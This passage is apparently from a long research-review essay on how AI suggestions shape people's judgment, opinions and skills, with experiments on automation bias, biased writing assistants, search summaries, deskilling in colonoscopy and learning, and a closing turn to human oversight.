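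Fourie's own paper shows how hard it is for readers to tell whether the thinking or the draft came first. Fourie used several AI models to map the literature, derive the mathematics, draft and revise, then checked the results and accepted responsibility for any errors. But readers can't tell from this disclosure whether Fourie worked out each argument before asking for a draft of it.

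## Judgment: how suggestions shape what people think and decide

Whether people think before or after they see an AI's text could affect their decisions as well as their writing. Someone who takes advice weighs it against their own view, or at least tests it. For example, a person whose car won't start might ask a chatbot why, read that the battery is probably flat, and check whether the headlights still work. Someone who asks the same question, gets the same answer and orders a new battery without checking has handed over the judgment.

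Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of Wharton business school call accepting AI answers uncritically "cognitive surrender". In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts it with using a calculator, which does one part of a task while the person stays in charge of the reasoning. Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot that, without their knowledge, gave either the right answer or a confident wrong one. Those who consulted it scored 25 percentage points higher than people without AI when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

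PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people rejected a chatbot's faulty advice 20 percent of the time under ordinary conditions, and 42 percent of the time when they could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Many participants could evidently have done more checking, though the feedback may have helped simply by revealing that this chatbot was unreliable. Accepting a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone surrendered their judgment, because a person can weigh bad advice carefully and still find it convincing.

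### Anchoring and automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they accept a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. A writer might accept a spell-checker's wrong correction, or miss "form" typed in place of "from" because the checker didn't underline it.

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. A buyer will probably offer more for a used bicycle advertised at £900 than for the same bicycle advertised at £600. An AI answer that appears before the user has thought about a question could have a similar effect.

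When the answer is a number, researchers often measure the influence of advice with this ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

The weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice they receive, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it. If a doctor first estimates 40 percent, the AI estimates 60 and the doctor settles on 50, the weight is 0.5. People ordinarily listen too little to human advisers. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite research in which people moved only about 30 percent of the way towards such advice, when moving about halfway would usually have been sensible. In a study of AI assessments of cancer risk, family doctors moved about 54 percent of the way.

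Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone the first time and repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. They became more accurate overall, but about 7 percent of the time, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. A time limit made these errors larger and increased the AI's influence, but it didn't make the errors more frequent.

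Some of the 7 percent may be unrelated to AI, since experts can change their minds over two weeks and no group repeated the task without AI. An expert who sensibly averaged their own estimate with that of a good AI would also show the influence that Rosbach and colleagues describe as anchoring.

### AI first or own answer first

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 70 American doctors, found no advantage in committing to a view before seeing the AI's, although one would be expected if the first answer acts as an anchor. Some doctors consulted an AI built on GPT-4 from the start of each case, and others wrote down their own assessment first. The doctors who started with the AI scored 85 percent, and those who started alone scored 82 percent, a difference that chance could explain. The second group had scored 75 percent before consulting the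 AI.

On final diagnoses and next steps, the doctors who started with the AI did significantly better, by about 9 percent. A flaw in the design may explain this. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but when doctors entered their own answers with the case, those answers appear from the transcripts to have influenced its analysis. The doctors who went first may therefore have received worse advice.

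Answering first also doesn't stop people from following an AI. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the judgment of a deliberately biased AI. They changed their answer in about 33 percent of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, and in 0.3 percent of those where it agreed.

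Committing to an answer can create the opposite problem, because people may defend it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. Teams did better than either the humans or the AI alone. They missed about 4 percent of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them less than 2 percent of the time. But when one of the AI systems agreed with a team's wrong answer, teams missed more than 60 percent of those opportunities.

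These players knew the subject well and had a strong reason to win, so they probably resisted bad suggestions better than most people would. But their results suggest that the best order depends on which error is more likely. A person who tends to accept whatever the AI suggests should answer first, while an expert who rarely changes their mind might gain more from seeing the AI's reasoning early.

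### Suggestions that shift opinions

Many questions have no correct answer to check, and an AI can change what people think without their noticing. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some wrote with an assistant that argued for one side. The assistant influenced both the opinions in their posts and those they reported in a survey afterwards. Bhat and colleagues later argued that such suggestions anchor writers' thoughts by affecting which ideas feel natural to pursue next.

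Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch, Mor Naaman and three colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Science Advances, March 2026). They ran two experiments with 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without help. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed and could accept them by pressing the tab key. The suggestions came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but received no suggestions. Everyone then reported their opinion of testing, among questions on unrelated subjects that helped hide the study's purpose.

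On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The average would shift that much if about half of them moved one step, for example from "not sure" to mild support. The suggestions had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift.

Roughly 30 percent of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions also shifted. This subgroup selected itself, so comparing it with the people who wrote alone is less reliable. But people who rejected every argument for testing were presumably less favourable to it to begin with, which should have made a shift towards testing harder to find.

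The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now used GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while people who wrote without it did not. This rules out different starting views as the explanation for the difference between the groups.

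Before the writing task, the researchers warned some participants that the assistant was biased, and they told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in participants' views. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. In earlier research, telling consumers about a default also didn't weaken its effect.

One reason may be that people don't think a warning applies to text that seems sensible. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People may also form opinions partly by observing what they have written. Williams-Ceci also suggested that the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards, or that people adjust their opinions to match their essays. The experiments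 weren't designed to separate these explanations.

The suggestions appeared without people asking for them, but the study measured the effect of having a biased assistant, not of having one on by default. It also measured opinions only shortly after people wrote. A half-point shift matters much less if it disappears by the next morning than if it lasts until an election. Daily exposure could either strengthen the effect or teach people to ignore the suggestions. Even without instructions to take a side, a commercial assistant may have unintended political leanings from its training. Naaman asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts.

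### Opinions from a search page

Search summaries can also influence opinions, even when the reader writes nothing. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed 12 results, of which four emphasised benefits, four emphasised harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw an AI summary of about 100 words that covered only the benefits or only the harms, while the rest saw no summary.

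The summaries moved people's attitudes about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, in the direction the summary leaned. Every fact in them was already in the search results, and people with and without a summary spent about the same time on the page. The shift therefore seems to have come from which facts the summaries included, rather than from new information or extra reading.

Half the summaries were at the top of the page and half were in the middle. Those at the top had a significantly stronger effect on attitudes, with an estimated shift of about 0.5 points, compared with 0.3 for those in the middle. Position did not significantly affect people's intention to consume the product or their support for restrictions on it. Moving a summary down the page might therefore reduce its influence without removing it.

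The participants couldn't click on the results, and they hadn't chosen the topic. Someone deciding whether to give a child raw milk would probably read more than one page. Real summaries may also mention both benefits and harms, which would make them sway readers less. But summaries that favoured a product had more influence on people who knew little about it, who are also the people most likely to search.

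The effect could add up because Google shows so many summaries. For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 searches in 2024 and 2025. In the United States, the share that produced an AI answer rose from 42 to 67 percent. Worldwide, the share for searches about Covid rose from 1 to 66 percent. Because the searches were identical, the increase came from changes at Google, not from changes in what users asked. Someone who never changed a setting would have seen many more AI answers about Covid, a disputed medical subject. AI answers were also less varied than ordinary results.

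### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Sometimes the best judgment is that one doesn't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to test whether AI affects people's willingness to say so. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, choosing ones that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

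In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 percent. In another, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when AI was available, but the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent. Some people must have gotten questions wrong that they would have answered correctly without AI.

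In a rough comparison of two of the experiments, showing AI advice automatically reduced "I don't know" responses only slightly more than offering it on request. When people had to request the advice, access to it cut these responses from 32 to 2 percent. In a later experiment that displayed the advice automatically, they fell from 35 to 1 percent. People who had to ask did so for 5.3 of the six questions on average, so the automatic display could not increase use much.

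Accepting the advice may have been reasonable. People lose nothing by guessing when nothing is at stake. In some experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid people 10 cents for a right answer and took away 10 cents for a wrong one. Answering then made sense if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong, and many people would reasonably expect that of an AI. Newer models often answered most of the same questions correctly.

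The expectation cost people money in the experiment with automatic advice, though. The average results imply that people who saw the advice lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 4 cents for people who didn't. The incentive made them somewhat more willing to decline, but they still did so for only 7 percent of questions, compared with 39 percent without AI. They had misjudged when to trust the AI, and nothing in its fluent answers indicated that language models often make up tiny details in films.

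### AI before every answer

AI advice can correct people's errors as well as cause them. In August 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, tested this with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compares four groups. The first had no AI. The second could click to chat with an assistant running on Google's Gemini. The third had to consult the assistant before every answer. The fourth also had to consult it, but it asked questions to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

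One scenario tested the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to stick with something because one has already paid for it. Participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned of a better room that was free. Some had paid a nonrefundable $300 fee and others a $30 deposit. The money was gone either way, but people who had paid more were more likely to keep the room they had booked.

Another experiment tested outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out. Participants read about a taxi driver who chose a route that makes 11 percent of drivers late over one that makes 15 percent late. They were more likely to switch to the worse route next time if they read that the passenger had missed the flight.

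The decoy scenario offered a choice between a cheap online magazine subscription and a $125 subscription to both the print and online editions. Half the participants also saw a print-only subscription for $125, which is worse than getting both editions for the same price. This extra option can make the combined subscription look like a bargain and draw people away from the cheap one.

The table gives the size of each effect in percentage points, as calculated from BIT's estimates.

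| Scenario | No AI | AI on click | AI before every answer | AI that prompts reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Decoy | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

Having to consult the AI roughly halved the sunk-cost effect and cut outcome bias by two-thirds, but it tripled the decoy effect. The quality of the advice probably explains the difference. In the meeting-room question, the assistant correctly recommended ignoring the money already spent. In the magazine question, BIT's own tests found that the assistant could identify the decoy, explain that it pushes people towards the expensive subscription, and then recommend that subscription as the logical choice. People were more consistent when the advice was sound and less consistent when it contradicted itself, so they apparently weren't good at telling sound advice from contradictory advice.

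BIT also tested anchoring with a number that participants knew was random. It asked them whether more or fewer than 100 (or 50,000) babies are born each day in the United States, and then asked for an estimate. The true figure is about 9,900. Without AI, the median estimate was about 24,000 higher with the larger number than with the smaller one. When people had to consult the AI, the difference was only 2,000. They may not have become better at resisting anchors, because they could have adopted the AI's answer instead of relying on the random number.

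Answers to later questions support this interpretation. BIT removed the AI and gave everyone new problems about sunk costs and decoys, and the groups did not differ significantly. Even the assistant that encouraged reflection had no detectable lasting effect, although it made people's answers to two related moral dilemmas more consistent while they were using it.

BIT describes the third group as having AI "by default", but its members had to send the assistant at least one message before they could answer. A real default would show the advice on the screen and let people ignore it, which would probably have a smaller effect. A company therefore can't use the experiment to predict what would happen if it turned such advice on for everyone.

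Of those who had to consult the assistant for answers, 30 percent didn't finish, compared with 6 percent of people without AI. The extra work may have driven away impatient people, leaving a more careful group that would have shown less bias anyway.

Dropout could easily explain part of these results but probably not all of them. If everyone who quit because of the AI would have finished without it, such people would make up about 26 percent of the finishers in the group without AI. For dropout to account for the whole fall in outcome bias from 32 to 10 points, the effect among them would have to be about 96 points, close to the maximum of 100. For the sunk-cost result, it would have to be about 67 points, more than twice the average. In BIT's own worst-case calculations, some of the effects could shrink substantially or even reverse.

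### Letting the AI bargain

If people sometimes spoil good advice, they might do better to let the AI decide. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested this with 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip was worth different amounts to different players, so a trade could benefit both sides. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An adviser recommended a move that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made the move without the player's approval. Players could decline the help on any turn.

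When asked which AI they would use again, 44 percent of participants chose the adviser, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach, while the rest wanted none. Yet groups gained most with the delegate. In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved about 54 percent of the maximum possible gain. Access to the delegate raised that share by an estimated 8 percentage points, while the adviser and the coach made almost no difference.

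Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to a "human filter". Players with an adviser often changed or ignored its proposals and returned to cautious, even-handed trades. One player who preferred the adviser liked still having "full control", a benefit the game's score doesn't measure.

The evidence for the delegate is weaker than the headline suggests. Its advantage was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help at once. The players without AI came from the earlier study, so people were not randomly assigned to AI or no AI. Groups with a delegate also reached an estimated 62 percent or so of the maximum, slightly above the 60 percent that the AI achieved in simulations when it played every position. Since many players never let the delegate propose a trade, some of the advantage may be luck.

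The time limit also favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and the AI took about 11 seconds to respond. Players with an adviser or a coach had to read the response and decide in the time left, while those with a delegate had nothing more to do. An adviser might do better in a negotiation that lasts a week.

The details of the trades also complicate the "human filter" explanation. Completed trades that were proposed with AI help created almost as much value with an adviser as with a delegate. The larger difference was in trades that players proposed themselves, which were better in games with a delegate. Zhu and colleagues think the delegates' proposals improved the trades available to everyone. If so, a player could benefit from other people's delegation without giving up any decisions.

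### When accepting is reasonable

Accepting an AI's answer without much thought is reasonable if the AI is better at the task and its mistakes do little harm. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, consulting the chatbot raised scores by 25 points when it was right and lowered them by 15 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, consulting it would raise the average score as long as it was right more than 37.5 percent of the time. But if losing a correct answer did three times as much harm as gaining one did good, the chatbot would have to be right more than 64 percent of the time to be worth consulting.

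Checking an AI's suggestions is worthwhile only if the person can tell which ones are wrong. Suppose an AI is right 90 percent of the time. A user who corrects 30 percent of its errors raises accuracy by 3 percentage points, but if they also replace 5 percent of its right answers with wrong ones, they lose 4.5 points. They would have done better to accept everything. If the AI were right only 60 percent of the time, the same habits would gain 12 points and lose 3.

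Everett and colleagues' trial gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. The AI alone scored at least as high as the doctors who worked with it (90 percent in the paper's abstract, 87 percent in its results section). The differences weren't statistically significant, so the doctors may have neither improved nor worsened its answers.

People often lack a good way to spot errors. When the quiz players in Gor and colleagues' study disagreed with an AI, its stated confidence was almost useless for deciding who was right. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question helped more, because players could check them. Everyday suggestions also differ in how easily people can check them. A traveler can compare a suggested flight time with the ticket, but someone asking about an unfamiliar medicine may have nothing to compare the answer with.

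On questions of value, an AI can have more information than the user without being better placed to decide. For example, it may give more accurate figures for how often courts convict innocent people, but whether that risk makes the death penalty unacceptable depends partly on what the user cares about. A user who adopts the AI's conclusion along with its facts has let the AI make a decision that facts alone can't settle.

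People who ask an AI for advice have at least decided that it might help with the question. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, participants requested advice on an average of 5.3 of the six questions when nothing was at stake and 4.5 when they could lose money. When advice appears by default, people don't get to make that decision, and those who would rather not see it on a particular question have to disregard an answer they have already read.

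## Skill: what people can do when the AI is taken away

The fourth step of the argument is that people who hand work over to an AI may lose the skills they would have used to do it, or never gain them. Researchers usually test this by letting some people use AI for a while, taking it away, and comparing them with people who never had it.

### Why people do worse without AI

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills* describes a 2018 study of accountants who lost their automated software after using it for more than a decade. They had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, an example of deskilling. A trainee who joined the office after the software arrived would never have learned those tasks, which is called never-skilling.

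Another accountant might remember how to do the work by hand but put less effort into it and do it carelessly, because it now feels tedious. Some skills are also no longer needed. Few accountants can add a long column of figures in their heads as quickly as their predecessors could, but this doesn't harm their clients.

The careless accountant, the trainee and the accountant who forgot how to do the task can all get the same poor score on a test without AI, but they need different remedies. A bonus for correct work should help the careless accountant but not the trainee, who needs teaching. The accountant who forgot would probably relearn the task faster than the trainee could learn it. People may also need a skill to check the work even if nobody needs it to do the work.

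In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating an industrial process leaves its operators with the tasks the machine can't do, including taking over when it fails. These tasks require the most skill, but the operators get little practice once the process is automated.

Airline pilots face the same problem because the autopilot does most of the flying. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still handle the controls well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. This finding is relevant to generative AI, which mostly takes over mental tasks.

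### Ten minutes with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some people had a chatbot beside the problems. It already had each solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to do alone. They could skip any problem.

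The second trial repeated the first with better controls, and the third used reading-comprehension questions. The table shows how people did on the last three problems.

| Trial | Solved, after using AI | Solved, without AI throughout | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
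| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could reach three by copying its answers. This removed 25 percent of the group without AI and only 3 percent of the group with it, so more people who struggled with fractions stayed in the AI group. In the second trial, they based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before anyone had AI. The gap shrank from 16 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

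The people without AI probably did better because they had just practised on a dozen similar problems, while many of the others had copied answers. Since ten minutes with a chatbot can't have made adults forget fractions, the AI group had more likely missed a chance to improve, which is never-skilling on a very small scale.

Lower effort probably explains some of the gap too. People earned nothing extra for correct answers and lost nothing by skipping. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels slow. But even if everyone who skipped a problem because of the AI would otherwise have solved it, the extra skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each trial.

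The trials tested people minutes after they lost the AI, so the effect might be gone by the next day. It also doesn't appear in every experiment of this kind. When the Behavioural Insights Team removed its assistant, people who had used it did about as well on new problems as people who hadn't.

### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used before. Half had a chatbot that could write all the code on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

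The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The group with AI finished the tasks about two minutes faster, a difference that chance could explain. The quiz gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing those errors themselves.

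Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation* questions the popular reading that the trial proves AI makes people "slower and dumber". The programmers who used AI were slightly faster, and they didn't lose any ability they had before. They learned less about one library in about half an hour, while working for a flat fee under instructions to finish as fast as possible. A programmer who expected to maintain the code for a year might have studied it more carefully.

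Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they used the chatbot. Twelve relied on it to write or repair their code and averaged about 33 percent on the quiz. The other 12 asked about concepts or for explanations of the code and averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as people without AI. Two of these 12 had the chatbot write the code first, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86 percent.

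People who typed out the chatbot's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it. Spending longer on the code apparently didn't help unless people also thought about it.

### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to flag possible adenomas on the screen. The doctors still did some examinations without it.

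Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations in the three months after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the later period.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, since the 95 percent interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that other things may have changed between the two periods, including the season and the mix of patients. If the centres tended to use the AI for patients at higher risk, for example, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find.

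The mix of patients would have had to change a lot to explain the whole drop. For example, if doctors found adenomas in 40 percent of older patients and 20 percent of younger ones, the share of older patients would have had to fall from 42 to 12 percent. Budzyń and colleagues found that the drop remained after they adjusted for other factors. But several smaller changes could add up, and researchers can adjust only for what they have measured.

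The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection fell more at centres that started with higher rates, which they took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are susceptible. The pattern could also be a statistical effect, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, with or without AI.

A comparison with similar centres that had no AI during the same six months would account for seasons and general trends. Better still, researchers could choose at random which centres get the AI first, and record every patient's risk.

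Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Each had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, and it would be surprising if they forgot in three months what an adenoma looks like. The paper suggests that doctors used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. If so, the cause is lower effort, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, though patients are worse off in the meantime under either explanation.

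The drop might be acceptable if the AI finds many more adenomas when it is on. Randomised trials suggested it would, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on this benefit.

### Students who learned more with AI

Access to AI can also improve what people later do without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI they liked. About a week later, everyone took a test and wrote another essay on the same topic without AI.

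On the later test, students who had been allowed AI scored about 5 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 49.5 percent. Graders also rated their later essays about 0.4 points higher on a ten-point scale for both clarity and relevance to the question. Their ratings for overall quality were 0.3 points higher, but that difference could be due to chance. The students had already spent a session on the topic, so the better essays may reflect more knowledge of the topic (blockchain, for example) rather than better writing skills.

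This experiment and the programming trial rewarded different behaviour, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The programmers had reason to finish quickly, whereas the students couldn't leave early and earned lottery tickets for correct answers and good essays. Students with AI spent as long on the task as those without it, but they spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. At home, a student could use AI to finish the essay in ten minutes and then do something else. Contractor and Reyes therefore don't conclude that widespread use of AI would raise learning overall.

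About half of the AI users in the study mostly had it explain things, and about a third mostly had it write for them. While using AI, the students who mostly had it write scored about 0.8 points higher on their essays than students without AI, but this advantage was gone a week later. On the later test, students who had asked for explanations scored about 5.5 points higher than the group without AI, and students who had asked for text scored about 3.6 points higher.

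These figures suggest that explanations helped more, but they don't establish it. Neither lead on the later test (5.5 and 3.6 points) was statistically significant, and the difference between them is small. Students also chose their own style, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning.

Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. On average, using AI improved people's later performance without it, by enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The results varied widely, and losses often occurred where the AI could do the practice for the learner.

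In an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, summarised in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), access to GPT-4 raised high-school students' scores on maths practice problems by 48 percent. On a later exam without AI, these students scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without it. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026), a study of a course on mathematical proofs, found that students with earlier access to AI got higher homework marks, but it detected no difference on the exam.

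*Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers a much longer period, using millions of records from a commercial maths platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that students could easily hand to AI with problems they couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned. The study didn't assign AI use at random, so it is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment, but it suggests that the losses aren't confined to short sessions with paid volunteers.

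### Asking for answers or for help

Across these studies, how people used AI seems to matter more than whether they had it. In the second fractions trial, 61 percent of the people with the chatbot said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems on their own. The 27 percent who had used it for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same share as people who never had the chatbot.

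Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with games in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*. People solved Connect Four or Othello puzzles with a chatbot, then solved similar ones alone. Those who had explained their thinking to the chatbot tended to do better alone, and those who had asked it for the solution tended to do worse. The researchers always gave the chatbot the best next move, so differences in the quality of its advice can't easily explain the result. But the correlations were modest, and better players may simply have had more thoughts to explain.

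In the fractions trial, about 12 percent of the people with the chatbot never used it. They solved 89 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for people who had no chatbot. Neither group had used AI, so using AI can't explain the difference. The people who ignored the chatbot were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start, although a short test beforehand didn't detect a significant difference. Similarly, people who ask for hints may already be more skilled or motivated than people who ask for answers.

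Experiments that assign the kind of help at random avoid this problem. Bastani and colleagues gave another group of students a version of GPT-4 that offered teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. This removed most of the harm to their exam scores.

*Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) describes a longer experiment, in which Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave 216 chess club members a 12-week training programme. About half of the players were 18 or younger. When a position contained an especially good move, the software alerted every player without revealing the move. Some players, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed it (*AI-Enabled Chess Training* shows both versions).

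Players who could press a button to have AI reveal the move improved by 30 percent over 12 weeks, while players without the button improved by 64 percent, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Players with the button pressed it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last, even though they knew they were relying on it too much. Using it harmed their learning in positions they could have solved with some effort, but made little difference in very easy or very hard ones.

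Players with the button also played 24 percent fewer training games, and many said pressing it made training less rewarding. Less practice probably explains only part of the gap. If improvement were proportional to the number of games played, playing 24 percent fewer would reduce a gain of 64 percent to about 49 percent, still well above 30 percent.

This trial is the strongest evidence that easy access to answers can reduce learning, because it lasted for months and the players didn't choose whether to have the button. But no group trained without AI, so it doesn't show whether players with the button would have learned more from ordinary practice.

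### When the answer comes first

None of these trials varied whether the AI was on by default, so any conclusion about defaults is an inference from them. When a product opens with a finished answer, the easiest thing to do is accept it, and someone who wanted only a hint has already seen the solution. People using a chat box at least have to work out what to ask.

Shen and Tamkin saw some programmers reread the instructions and rewrite their questions before sending them, and they think this effort may have helped people learn. They expect larger losses from autocomplete and from AI agents, which don't require people to write a question each time.

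*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the effect of convenience. In the study, 124 people worked on logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order, and they earned one point for each puzzle they solved. Some people had no AI, while others could use it to reveal the position of one object for a deduction of either 0.1 or 0.18 points. People with the smaller deduction asked for help about twice as often, 6.7 times on average compared with 3.3.

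Everyone then solved more puzzles alone. People who had worked without AI placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute than at the start of the experiment, compared with 1.66 more for people who had paid the higher price and 1.32 more for people who had paid the lower one. This order fits the idea that easy help replaces practice, but the differences could plausibly be due to chance. How long people worked before asking for help predicted their improvement better than how often they asked. An AI answer that appears by default would leave them no time to work on the puzzle first.

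The average effect of a default might still be small. If opening with an answer led 20 of every 100 people to take answers instead of hints, and that choice caused the whole 11-point difference between the two styles in the fractions trial, the average score would fall by about 2 points. The effect could be smaller, since part of the 11 points probably reflects differences between the people who chose each style. It could also be larger if the same thing happened every day for years.

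Automatic help can be an alert instead of a finished answer, and in the chess trial the players who had only automatic alerts improved most. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports two five-week experiments with physics students. In one, compulsory AI hints raised the scores of weaker students but not those of the strongest, who became worse at managing their own learning. In the other, help on request raised the strongest students' scores. The same default could therefore help some students in a class and hold back others.

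Students can also learn more when AI is available from the start than when they have to wait for it. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students had 25 minutes to study an economics text. Those who had an AI tutor throughout scored 8.6 percent higher on a test than those with only the text. Those who got the tutor after ten minutes of reading alone scored 3.4 percent higher than the text-only group, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected the students who waited to do better than those who had the tutor throughout. The difference between these two groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.066).

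The tutor in that experiment responded only when students asked questions, and the students had no assignment it could complete for them. Making such a tutor available by default is very different from turning on a feature that fills in homework.

Beginners probably have the most to lose when AI gives them a finished answer. Most of the experiments involve people practising or learning something, while the evidence that experts lose established skills comes mainly from the colonoscopy study and older cases such as the accountants. A 12-year-old who starts every paragraph from an AI draft may never learn to write one alone, whereas a 50-year-old who lets Gmail draft a reply has already written thousands of emails and may lose very little.

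## Oversight: when approval becomes automatic

The fifth step of the argument is that people with less skill and a habit of accepting AI output will oversee the AI in name only. Skill matters because nobody can correct a mistake they don't recognise. But an expert can approve a bad draft without reading it, so oversight can fail even if people keep their skills.

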